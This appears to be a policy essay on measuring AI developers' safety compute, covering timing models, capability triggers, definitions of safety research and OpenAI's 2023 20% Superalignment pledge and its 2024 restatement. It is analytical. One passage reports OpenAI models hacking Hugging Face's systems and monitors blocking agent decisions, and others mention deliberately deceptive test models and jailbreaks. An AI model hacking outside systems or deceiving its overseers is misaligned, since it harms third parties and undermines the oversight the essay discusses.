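- Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan finds that the developer should spend more on safety early, relative to what it spends on customers. Let s be safety's share of compute and i the customers' share. If safety research stays equally productive throughout, the ratio s/i changes at this rate under the optimal policy:

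rate of change of ln(s/i) = −2 × (current danger ÷ remaining danger) − G + 2r − (growth in model quality)

Current danger is the risk per month, and remaining danger is all the risk still to come. G is the growth rate of compute, and r is the rate at which the regulator discounts future services. The danger term is negative because knowledge acquired later protects less of the remaining period. The compute and quality terms are negative because a given share of compute does more for customers as the fleet grows and the models improve, so customers lose more when it is taken from them. Only the discounting term is positive, and at 3% a year it is small. Compute growth net of discounting alone makes the ratio fall by at least 10.46% a month.

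The safety team's compute can still grow under front-loading in this sense. Suppose research keeps 50% of compute while safety starts with 20% and customers with 30%. If the ratio falls at the minimum rate, safety has 12.8% after six months and customers have 37.2%. The fleet has doubled by then, so safety has 28% more compute than it started with. The other two terms make the fall steeper.

A fixed 20% pledge also gives safety a falling share. In a fleet that doubles every six months, that share would fall to 5% after one year and keep falling, whereas Gan requires every policy to give safety at least 5%.

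In the simulation, front-loaded safety research that takes compute only from serving customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the more optimistic case. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that could also take compute from capability research. Taking compute from capability research slows the arrival of more dangerous models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays the better service that customers would get at the end.

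The result depends on assumptions about how safety research works. It would reverse if safety research became more productive quickly enough as models improved, which is the argument for waiting. If productivity rises steadily with capability, the result can reverse only if productivity grows more than 3.16-fold over the period. Nobody has measured this growth, but much stronger AI research assistants could plausibly raise productivity more than threefold.

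In Gan's model, safety knowledge also grows with safety's *share* of compute. If the compute-using part of the research instead grows with the square root of the fleet, the growth terms cancel, and the case for spending early depends on the other two terms. Earlier economic models favored spending later because a richer society values extra consumption less and can afford more safety, whereas Gan's regulator gives customer services the same weight at every date. Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the period does.

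All the probabilities come from a calibrated simulation and follow from the chosen judgments, so they are not estimates of real risk. The model includes only one developer, a regulator that can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the rules, and a rival represented only by the 12-month limit. The direction of the timing result seems more informative than the 51%.

### Capability triggers

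ptd (2026), in the November LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes that developers commit to giving safety 25% of compute by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many AI tests into one number. The share would rise as models became more capable. ptd puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 169.

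The 25% is the midpoint of 20–30%, the low-end range for the share of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. The 205 is based on a comparison of damage. ptd puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and that of the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3–6 billion. ptd also assumes that danger doubles with every five ECI points, based on a past relationship between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete. Chernobyl's cost is 117 to 233 times the hack's, or about seven to eight doublings. At five points per doubling, that adds about 34 to 39 points to 169, giving roughly 203 to 208.

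ptd describes the doubling assumption as heavily simplified and inaccurate, and it's hard to see why a power plant's construction budget should determine how a software company uses its chips. The proposal's real argument is that a modest commitment with a clear condition could actually happen, and would set a precedent for stronger ones.

Such a trigger fixes how capable models may become before the developer has to act, but leaves the date and the amount of compute open. If the index rises 15 points a year, models will go from 169 to 205 in 2.4 years. At 30 points a year, they will take 1.2 years. The commitment takes effect sooner if progress speeds up, which is an advantage over a calendar date. But if the imaginary developer's fleet triples every year, 25% of it would be about 3,500 units in the slow case and about 930 in the fast one. Faster progress would leave safety with less compute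 when models reach the trigger, unless the fleet also grew faster.

A trigger still needs a stated total, and it adds ambiguities of its own:

- **Whose model counts.** A developer might be bound by its own best model or by anyone's. If only released models count, it could keep a stronger one for internal use and delay the obligation.
- **Who measures it, and with which version of the index.** Scores can change when Epoch AI adds tests or revises its method. A developer close to the threshold would also have a reason to avoid testing its models thoroughly.
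- **What "by" means.** The developer could move the compute before its models reach 205, or start moving it when they do. It may not know a new model's score until it has finished training it, and by then it may have promised its chips to the next one.

Other thresholds are tied more directly to the danger than a test score is. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would set theirs at the point where AI's automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan's group isn't certain that the benefits of slowing development would outweigh the harms, so most of their recommendations are about preparing for a slowdown. Automation would probably be harder for outsiders to measure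 than a test score.

The level of the trigger also determines how long the extra compute has to work. ptd cites an estimate that AI better than top human experts would score about 210, five points above the proposed threshold. At 15 points a year, AI would close that gap in four months. At Gan's learning rate, a developer giving safety 25% of its compute needs about five months to halve the danger, compared with eight months at 5%. By these estimates, a developer that waited for a score of 205 before moving any compute wouldn't halve the danger before the stronger models arrived.

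## Which work counts as safety research

A developer has to decide which jobs are safety research before it can add up their compute, and the field has no agreed list. The imaginary developer's share counted all 30 units of compute its safety team used as safety research. The definition of safety research can affect the share more than the choice of total does. Switching the total from research compute to the whole fleet halved the imaginary developer's share, from 6% to 3%. In the worked example below, different definitions move the share between 5% and 17%.

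### The hard cases

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, such as which internal signals appear when it gives a false answer. Almost everyone counts it as safety research. But a researcher who finds out why a model loses track of long documents has also found a way to make it better at reading them.

Alignment experiments test whether a model does what its developers intended, and ways of making it do so. A team might train a small model to deceive its users, then check whether ordinary training removes the deception. Few people would object to counting that as safety research. An experiment in getting models to follow long instructions more faithfully is harder to classify, because it both reduces unwanted behaviour and improves the product.

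Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results help the developer decide whether to hold the model back or add safeguards, though the test itself doesn't make the model safer. They also show how good the model is at biology and hacking, and if the developer then trains the model on similar tasks, the evaluation has become part of the capabilities programme.

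Training from human feedback is probably the most disputed case. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. It also turned raw text predictors into chatbots that people wanted to use, and alignment researchers often cite it as safety work that makes models more capable.

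Training a misuse classifier, a model that checks customers' requests, is research, while running it is closer to serving customers. Dean and Larsen list "safeguard classifiers" separately from research and development (R&D). In their illustration of a company that isn't slowing down, the classifiers and R&D with minimal benefit to capabilities each take 4% of all compute. That R&D is 5.9% of the company's total R&D compute. Adding the classifiers to both the numerator and the denominator raises the share to 11.1%.

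A developer's own AI agents also need monitoring, because they can cause harm. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the startup Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once, and its monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000. This monitoring is safety work, but the company needs it only because it uses agents to build models faster. As it adds agents, it needs more monitoring, so the share of its compute that goes to safety can rise even if nobody has learned anything new about safety.

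Security work includes protecting model files from theft and keeping agents inside their test environments. It takes many people but usually little compute, so counting it as safety research changes a headcount far more than a compute share. An exception would be a developer that runs thousands of agents to search its own software for weaknesses.

### The same developer at 5% and at 17%

Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of research compute. The table adds the doubtful categories one at a time.

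| Category | Units | Safety compute so far | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| Alignment evaluations | 30 | 50 | 5% |
| Human-feedback training | 60 | 110 | 11% |
| Classifier training | 20 | 130 | 13% |
| Agent monitoring | 40 | 170 | 17% |
| Other work | 830 | 170 | 17% |

If the developer had promised 10% of its compute to safety research, it would need to double its interpretability and alignment work under the narrowest definition, but it would already have kept the promise if human-feedback training counted. A company that defines safety research after making a pledge can therefore choose whether it has kept the pledge.

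The same percentage can also describe different work. A developer gets 11% if it counts human-feedback training but leaves out classifiers and monitoring, and also if it leaves out human-feedback training and counts the other four categories. If the developer doubles its agent monitoring by taking 40 units from other work, the safety share rises from 17% to 21% under the widest definition but stays at 5% under the narrowest.

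The label on a figure can easily change when other people repeat it. When Anthropic reported its safety compute in September 2026, Infobae listed alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of the work, while Ghaffary said the same compute went to "safety monitoring". In the example, the first description covers 50 units and the second covers 40, with no jobs in common.

### Rules for mixed work

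A developer that wants one number needs a rule for mixed work, which makes models both safer and more capable. It could classify jobs by purpose, counting a job as safety research if the researcher ran it to make models safer. The researcher knows the purpose before the job starts, and safety work with a commercial side benefit still counts. But the developer can raise its reported safety share by describing the same work differently. In the example, moving the human-feedback team under the head of safety would add 60 units to safety compute without changing the jobs the team runs.

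It also isn't obvious whose purpose counts. The engineer running the job may worry about harmful answers, while the manager who approved the chips wanted a more popular chatbot. A stricter test excludes any job the company would have run even if it didn't care about safety. Most human-feedback training would probably fail, since a chatbot needs it anyway, and most interpretability research would probably pass. Classifying work by purpose favours developers with large, well-known safety teams, because outsiders tend to believe their descriptions of their work.

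Classifying work by effect means asking what it does to models, regardless of intent, so relabeling a project doesn't change how it is counted. But nobody knows the effects until later, and a failed attempt to make a model better at coding has no effect on its capabilities, though nobody would call it safety research. In practice someone has to judge the likely effect, and the company's own staff know the most about that. A company can also split a project so that the half it reports looks harmless, or pay another firm to do the capabilities half on that firm's chips. This rule tends to produce low safety shares. It suits regulators and critics who want a figure that is difficult to inflate, but it disadvantages a developer whose best safety work also improves its products.

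An outsider can't show that half is the right fraction of the developer's human-feedback training compute to count as safety, rather than 20% or 80%. Counting half makes the developer's widest share 14%, and each ten-percentage-point change in the fraction moves that share by 0.6 points.

There may be no correct way to split the compute used for mixed work between safety and capabilities, just as there is no correct way to divide a sheep's feed between its wool and its meat. The AI Futures Project modelled a rule that gives safety 25% of compute, and assumed that this research would also speed up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. This counts the same chips in full towards safety and at a fifth of their value towards capabilities, which seems closer to how mixed work behaves. Splitting also favours developers with a lot of mixed work, because any fraction above zero adds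 to their safety total.

The developer could also count all its mixed work as either safety or capabilities. Counting it as safety gives absurd results, because a huge final training run with a little refusal training would become safety research. Counting it as capabilities is more sensible, and in the example gives 11% if human-feedback training is the only mixed category.

A developer can respond to this last rule by separating pure safety experiments from mixed ones, which does little harm and makes its records easier to read. It can also label a mixed job as pure safety work, so someone still has to check the labels. The rule favours developers that keep safety research in a separate team and gives little credit to those that build it into the main training process.

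### Dean and Larsen's line

Dean and Larsen classify compute by its effect. They count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if the work also makes models safer. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. In the worked example, all 60 units of human-feedback training would probably count as capabilities compute.

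They draw such a strict line because their disclosures are supposed to show whether a company that agreed to slow its capabilities research has done so. They argue that the exact boundary isn't very important for that purpose, as long as a company can't use compute on the non-capabilities side to make large capability gains.

They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Their own wording shows part of the difficulty. The general definition of capabilities R&D covers work with "any" positive effect on capabilities, but their category of non-capabilities R&D allows minimal effects, and the safety part of internal model use allows effects that aren't significant. Read strictly, "any" could move the example's 20 units of interpretability to the capabilities side, which would lower the narrow safety share from 5% to 3%.

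Customer traffic is another edge case. Answering a customer isn't capabilities work, but if the developer later trains a model on the conversation, the same compute has also served capabilities work. In their illustration, Dean and Larsen assign 2% of compute to this overlap and 64% to ordinary capabilities R&D, which add up to the 66% they use for a company that isn't slowing down.

They also expect companies to misclassify work without anyone lying, because a company with a limit on its capabilities compute has a reason to classify every doubtful project as non-capabilities work. As a check, they suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each one used. If a company had misclassified 10% of its non-capabilities compute, 30 independent draws would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If it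 had misclassified 2%, the chance would be 45%. In either case, a reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), published the same day with feedback from Larsen, is a longer attempt at the same definition. It lists what a definition has to achieve. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies reframe their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. A definition that covered everything an AI company does would meet these conditions. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one so that companies can still use the rest of their compute for safety and give the public access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do.

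Westover and Sheffield would much rather classify harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which would cover most security work. If their distinction between safety and capabilities work proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for "narrow safety activities".

That bias makes sense for a limit on capabilities research, but it makes the remainder a poor measure of safety effort. The remainder leaves out safety work that also helps capabilities, and it can include narrow product development, which isn't safety research. A company could report a large non-capabilities share while doing almost no safety research.

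A strict definition that excludes any work that advances capabilities could also push researchers towards worse projects. Suppose one project would produce ten units of safety progress and one unit of capabilities progress, while another, equally expensive, would produce only one unit of safety progress. Only the second would count as safety research, but the first is better unless a unit of capabilities progress does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good.

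The line could also be drawn by risk. Under IFP's approach, companies past a threshold would move resources out of only the automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, so human-feedback training for a customer-service chatbot might be acceptable. This approach depends on correctly identifying the dangerous activities, which could be harder than deciding whether a project improves a model.

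The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, because most research probably mixes the two and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. It proposes counting compute towards a safety minimum if the company publishes the code and results. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would fund the research alone but share the benefits with its competitors. The regulator would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

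A company may keep its best models and methods out of work it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to those models and methods. The group would therefore allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture, and start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if it all went to capabilities. The rule changes what companies want to do with the compute, but it doesn't measure how much of the published work was safety research.

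### Safety work spread through every team

Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a 2026 opinion column in Mint. That was about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. The count was generous in some ways, since it included security staff, temporary fellows and people who took part in bug bounty schemes. Developers sometimes object to such counts, saying that safety is part of everyone's work.

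OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and declined to give their own figures. Anthropic told the columnist that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that the estimate of 119 safety staff materially understated the number of people whose job was to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Google DeepMind described an extensive team contributing across the company. OpenAI has moved to a similarly broad view of compute, later describing its 2023 pledge as covering the whole company.

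Teams are a poor guide to which work counts as safety research. In the worked example, the researchers doing interpretability and alignment evaluations use 50 units of compute, while another 120 could be spread among the people who train the chatbot, protect the product and run the agents. Counting only the safety team's compute would miss those 120 units. Some safety work also has no compute of its own, as when an engineer removes material that would teach the model something dangerous from the data for a large training run.

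Outsiders who instead count what companies publish face other problems. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI and fell clearly at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate website. They also said that companies rarely publish research that improves their leading models, so the count left out most capabilities work. Finke admits that the link between these counts and the companies' real priorities is doubtful.

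The argument is weaker for compute than for staff time. A researcher can think about safety and capabilities in the same afternoon, which is hard to capture in a survey of staff time. But a company can log the owner, start time, code and GPU-hours of each job on a cluster, and most jobs would be easy to classify. In the example, 830 of the 1,000 units are clearly other work and 50 are safety research by almost any definition, so the real dispute is about the remaining 120. That uncertainty justifies giving a range, but not withholding the figure altogether.

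It also appears that a developer can hold this view and still produce a figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, included a measurement of how the company divides its compute, so someone there must have sorted the work into categories.

Another weakness of the argument is that a developer could use it to explain away any change. If it halved its dedicated safety team, it could say the work had moved into other teams, and nobody outside could tell whether that was true.

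A developer that believes safety is part of all its work could still report a minimum and a maximum. In the example, it would publish 5% for dedicated research and 17% with all the doubtful categories included, along with the units in each category and the rule it used to sort them. It could also describe its largest mixed jobs and what each did for safety, and estimate how much less compute its main training runs would have used without the safety steps.

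Keeping the same categories from year to year would make the figures much more useful. Suppose that a year later, interpretability and alignment evaluations fall from 50 units to 30, agent monitoring rises from 40 to 60, and nothing else changes. The maximum would still be 17%, so a developer that published only that number could truthfully say its safety share was steady, even though the minimum had dropped from 5% to 3%.

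## What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI stated its 20% compute commitment twice in its announcement of 5 July 2023, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to "the problem of superintelligence alignment".

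Someone who read only the opening paragraph would probably think the compute was for the new team, because OpenAI had just named it. The later passage commits the compute to solving the problem. There OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". Four years is the deadline for solving the problem in the opening paragraph, but the period over which OpenAI would provide the compute in the later passage.

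Three weeks later, Leike gave both versions in an interview that the podcaster Daniel Filan published as *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

### What the wording settles

People have argued most about what the compute was for. On the fuller wording, it was for a field of work, superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI described in some detail. It wanted to use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, to search automatically for bad behaviour and for worrying signals inside models, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests would catch them. OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. That remark is about the team, but since the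 compute was for superintelligence alignment, it is hard to see how work on ChatGPT's refusals would qualify.

In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 units of research compute, OpenAI's description would include the 50 units for interpretability and alignment evaluations but exclude most of the 120 units for human-feedback training, classifiers and agent monitoring. OpenAI argued in the announcement that training methods that depend on human supervision would stop working for AI much smarter than the supervisors.

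The promise leaves a large gap over whether compute used to scale up new alignment methods counts. OpenAI expected other teams to help with scaling these methods "up to deployment". If a product team trains the next chatbot with a method that the alignment researchers invented, some or all of that training run might count. Leike seems to have had something like this in mind. In August 2023 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". He said his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at scaling might then use a lot of the compute.

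In OpenAI's announcement of 5 July 2023, "to date" means up to that day. OpenAI didn't define "secured", but when Wiblin asked, Leike said it covered "everything we have access to right now" plus everything OpenAI had placed purchase orders for. That makes the total larger than the fleet running in July 2023, by an unknown amount, because OpenAI published neither its capacity nor its orders. It is also unclear whether to count data centres that Microsoft was planning for OpenAI's use but that OpenAI had not yet formally ordered anything from.

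OpenAI did not specify a unit for its promise. "Compute we've secured" could mean a number of chips, which would keep working for all four years, or an amount of chip time OpenAI had already bought, which would run out once used. A fifth of the chips for four years is four times as much compute as a fifth of the same chips' time for one year.

The four-year window ends in July 2027. Leike likewise told Filan that the goal was to solve the problem by "mid-2027".

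The announcement included no schedule, not even a first-year minimum. Leike's account of the research suggests he expected to use most of the compute late. He told Wiblin that none of the existing alignment methods was really ready to run at scale. He expected heavy demand once OpenAI had built an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a human expert, because the team would then want to run it as much as possible. Using most of the compute late would therefore have been legitimate, but outsiders couldn't have distinguished this from a broken promise until quite near the end of the pledge period.

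Nor does "dedicating" settle whether OpenAI meant to budget the compute or to make sure that somebody used it.

### Four amounts for one promise

Suppose a developer has a fleet of 100 units on 5 July 2023 and the fleet triples every year. It delivers about 7,280 unit-years by July 2027. The pledge could then be worth any of these:

| What the 20% applies to | Unit-years promised | Share of everything delivered |
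|---|---|---|
| All compute over the four years | 1,456 | 20% |
| Capacity running or on order in July 2023 | 216 | 3.0% |
| Capacity running in July 2023 | 80 | 1.1% |
| One year's output in July 2023, spread over four years | 20 | 0.3% |

The 80 unit-years come from the fixed pledge described earlier, which sets aside 20 units for four years. If the pledge is instead a fifth of one year's output, the developer owes 20 of the 100 unit-years that the original fleet can deliver in twelve months, and provides five of them each year for four years.

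The figure of 216 assumes that the developer has already ordered enough chips to triple its fleet in the first year, and that any chips added after July 2024 come from later orders. The capacity it had secured by the baseline date delivers about 182 unit-years in the first year, while the chips are arriving, and 300 in each of the next three, for a total of 1,082. A fifth of that is 216. If there were no outstanding orders, the figure would be 80, and if the orders ran further into the future, it would be higher.

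The 1,456 figure is the easiest to rule out. If OpenAI had meant a fifth of all its compute until 2027, it would have had no reason to write "secured to date", and Leike would have had no reason to mention purchase orders. It would also have been a strange promise for a company to make, because OpenAI would have been promising a fifth of data centres that nobody had financed yet, without knowing whether that would be 400 unit-years or 4,000. With a fixed baseline, it could calculate how much compute it was committing on the day it made the promise.

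Of the other three figures, 216 best fits Leike's explanation to Wiblin. The wording allows 20, but that reading is a bit strained, because people who talk about having "access to" compute usually mean chips they can run jobs on, not a stock of prepaid hours.

### Rough amounts for OpenAI

Quantifying the pledge requires a figure for OpenAI's capacity in July 2023, and there doesn't seem to be a public one. The earliest capacity OpenAI disclosed is the 0.2 gigawatts it had at the end of that year. The estimates below therefore assume that OpenAI had 50,000 H100-equivalents running in July 2023. This assumption is based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 386,000 at the end of 2024. If the fleet grew fourfold each year, it had about 96,000 at the end of 2023 and about 48,000 in the middle of that year. The actual number of chips would have been higher, since many were probably older and slower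 than the H100.

A fifth of 50,000 H100-equivalents is 10,000. Running for four years, they would deliver about 350 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $700 million at $2 an hour.

The next table stops at the end of 2025, two and a half years into the window, because later figures for OpenAI's capacity are forecasts. On the assumption above, the fleet had delivered about 1.14 million H100-equivalent years by then. The amounts for the fixed baselines are based on an even schedule, which OpenAI didn't promise.

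| What the 20% applies to | H100-equivalent years by end of 2025 | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of everything delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 228,000 | $4.0 billion | 20% |
| Capacity running or on order in July 2023 | 82,000 | $1.4 billion | 7.1% |
| Capacity running in July 2023 | 25,000 | $440 million | 2.2% |
| One year's output, spread over four years | 6,250 | $110 million | 0.5% |

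The 82,000 figure again depends on OpenAI having ordered all of its first year's growth in advance. At fourfold growth, that means 150,000 H100-equivalents, which may well be too many.

The 50,000 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the three smaller amounts would change in proportion. The largest would barely change, because OpenAI's fleet delivered most of its compute for the period in 2025, a year for which there are better estimates of the fleet's size.

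If OpenAI had thought of the pledge in megawatts, it would be larger. Tripling power capacity every year up to 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 implies about 115 megawatts in July, and a fifth of that is 23 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 chips provide about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 23 megawatts of them would provide about 28,000 H100-equivalents rather than 10,000, but nothing in the announcement required OpenAI to replace its chips.

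These amounts look large next to OpenAI's research compute in 2023 but small next to its fleet at the end of 2025. In 2024, about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and training. If the split was similar in July 2023, a fifth of all compute would have been about 27% of research compute on the first day, and few research teams anywhere get that much. By the end of 2025, the same 10,000 H100-equivalents were about 0.6% of OpenAI's fleet. The whole fleet could have delivered the entire four-year amount in a little over eight days, or in about a month if the pledge included chips on order.

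The 350 million GPU-hours in the pledge would be enough for one to four final training runs the size of GPT-4.5's, based on the range given earlier. This comparison matters because of Leike's remark about other teams scaling up the methods. If OpenAI counted a whole training run as superintelligence alignment because the run used an alignment method, one model could use up the pledged compute.

### How people read it in 2023

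Much of the press left out the baseline in the first day or two. The South China Morning Post sentence quoted earlier, about compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", ran almost word for word in Gulf News too, presumably from the same agency story. The sentence makes no sense, because nobody can already have secured something over the next four years. The natural way to read it is that OpenAI would set aside 20% of the compute it was going to have. In the 100-unit example, that reading raises the promise from 80 or 216 unit-years to 1,456. The South China Morning Post's headline also described the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's compute power.

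Other outlets kept the baseline. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* had "20% of today's secured computing power", a shorter and arguably clearer wording than the original. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) also got the total right but misdescribed the new team's work as focused on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. According to the announcement, other people at OpenAI were already working on those things.

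Readers who followed AI safety closely also disagreed about what the 20% covered. In one forum discussion, a writer pointed out that 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to date would be less than 20% of its future compute, because its compute was bound to grow, but he still thought the amount was far more than anyone had expected. A commenter replied that he was "pretty sure" OpenAI meant 20% of all the compute it would have over the next four years, unless it ended up with more than it was then projecting.

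"The compute we've secured to date over the next four years" can mean compute for the next four years that OpenAI had already arranged. On that reading, the total depends on what OpenAI expected in July 2023. If the 100-unit developer had expected its fleet to double every year, it would have projected about 2,160 unit-years, and a fifth of that is 433. If the fleet then tripled every year instead, the 433 would be 5.9% of the compute it delivered. The 433 is higher than the 216 because it includes planned compute as well as signed orders, and Leike mentioned only orders.

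In posts quoted by AIwire, Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and that the pledge was the largest investment in alignment ever made and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. At $700 million over four years, or more with the chips on order, it is easy to believe that the investment was the largest and possible that it exceeded all previous spending. Nobody outside OpenAI could check either claim, because the company gave no amount. Leike also shortened the pledge to "20% of compute", which is how most people remembered it.

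Wiblin raised the growth problem with Leike at the time on behalf of sceptical listeners, one of whom asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than its investment in alignment. Leike didn't dispute that the share would shrink. He said the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, and that it was an increase of a lot more than threefold. He was also "pretty confident" that a team with a good plan for using more compute could get it.

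Both points are reasonable but limited. A large increase from a low base lets researchers run experiments they couldn't run before, whatever happens elsewhere in the company. But the listener was asking whether safety work would keep pace with the models it was meant to make safe, and a comparison with past alignment budgets can't answer that. Leike himself expected more compute later, but OpenAI hadn't promised it.

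Even Wiblin, who asked the careful question, told listeners in his introduction to the episode that OpenAI would be giving "over 20%" of its computational resources to the project. He left out the baseline there, though he had included the words "so far" when he invited questions on another forum before the interview and wrote that Leike's team was being given the compute. Both descriptions were looser than Leike's own answers.

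By May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, had pointed out that the promised compute "may be quite little in 2027" because compute use was growing exponentially. He said he was confused about why people thought it was a big commitment. The 100-unit example supports his point about the share of compute. Leike's argument was about the absolute amount, so the two could have agreed on all the numbers.

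### What OpenAI told the Senate in 2024

In May 2024 Fortune reported that the Superalignment team had never received the compute it was promised. On 22 July, five US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about this and other reports on the company. The first of their twelve questions was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, the senators wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

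The senators cited the original announcement in a footnote but misstated two of its terms. They changed "compute we've secured to date" to all of OpenAI's computing resources, and superintelligence alignment to AI safety.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He wrote that in July 2023 the company had committed "at least 20 percent" of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over "a multi-year period". He added that OpenAI had "always intended" the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company rather than a single team, and that it was still keeping the commitment. His answer on the pledge does not include an amount of compute, yearly figures or a list of steps.

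Altman posted a matching statement on social media the next day, which NDTV (2024) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company, and that it had said so the previous July.

| Statement | Share | Total | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
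| Senators' question, July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety, across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts, across the company | Not stated |

Kwon's wording was more careful than Altman's. A reader who already knows about the baseline can tell that "had secured" refers to July 2023. Nothing in Altman's version would suggest to a newcomer that the total was a fixed amount from a year before, and "at least" in front of the percentage makes the promise read as a minimum share of everything OpenAI has.

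News reports changed the wording of the two statements further. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarised the letter as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years, omitting the words "had secured". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* changed Altman's "at least 20%" to "up to 20%", which a company could satisfy by giving safety 1% of its compute.

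### Whether the letter was misleading

Stein-Perlman called the letter "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at or close to OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment, and he had never heard anyone suggest otherwise before the company did. He admitted that he hadn't found a fully explicit statement from OpenAI or its leaders that the compute was for the team.

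Stein-Perlman also thought most people were confused about whether OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute or a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. In his view, OpenAI could see that its announcement had confused people and did nothing to clear it up. When the senators asked about 20 percent of "its computing resources", Kwon could have told them that the amount was fixed in 2023 and that OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver it. Stein-Perlman described the sentence Kwon wrote as close to the most misleading way of making that point.

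He later reread the fuller passage in the announcement and corrected himself, writing that OpenAI had committed the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. In his view, this still excluded the people who train the released chatbots and the near-term work of the teams that deal with the safety and dangerous capabilities of current models. He also maintained that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the promise because it denied the team compute and gave it no plan for when the compute would come. He did not believe OpenAI had done this because other safety work needed the chips.

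Kwon's claim that OpenAI never meant the compute for one team alone seems right, and there is better evidence for it than the announcement alone. In August 2023, a year before the senators asked, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and that another team might spend much of it. Leike was leading the team at the time and had no dispute to win.

Kwon's claim about "AI safety" is much weaker. In the same interview, Leike separated his project from fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and monitoring for abuse, which he said had to continue but belonged with the ChatGPT product. Nothing in the 2023 announcement or in either interview suggests that the pledged compute would be used for that work. Kwon therefore corrected a misreading about the team but added one about the kind of work included, which makes the pledge much easier for OpenAI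 to satisfy. The developer in the earlier example, which devotes 5% of its research compute to interpretability and alignment evaluations and 17% to safety of every kind, would be far from 20% under the 2023 description and close to it under Kwon's.

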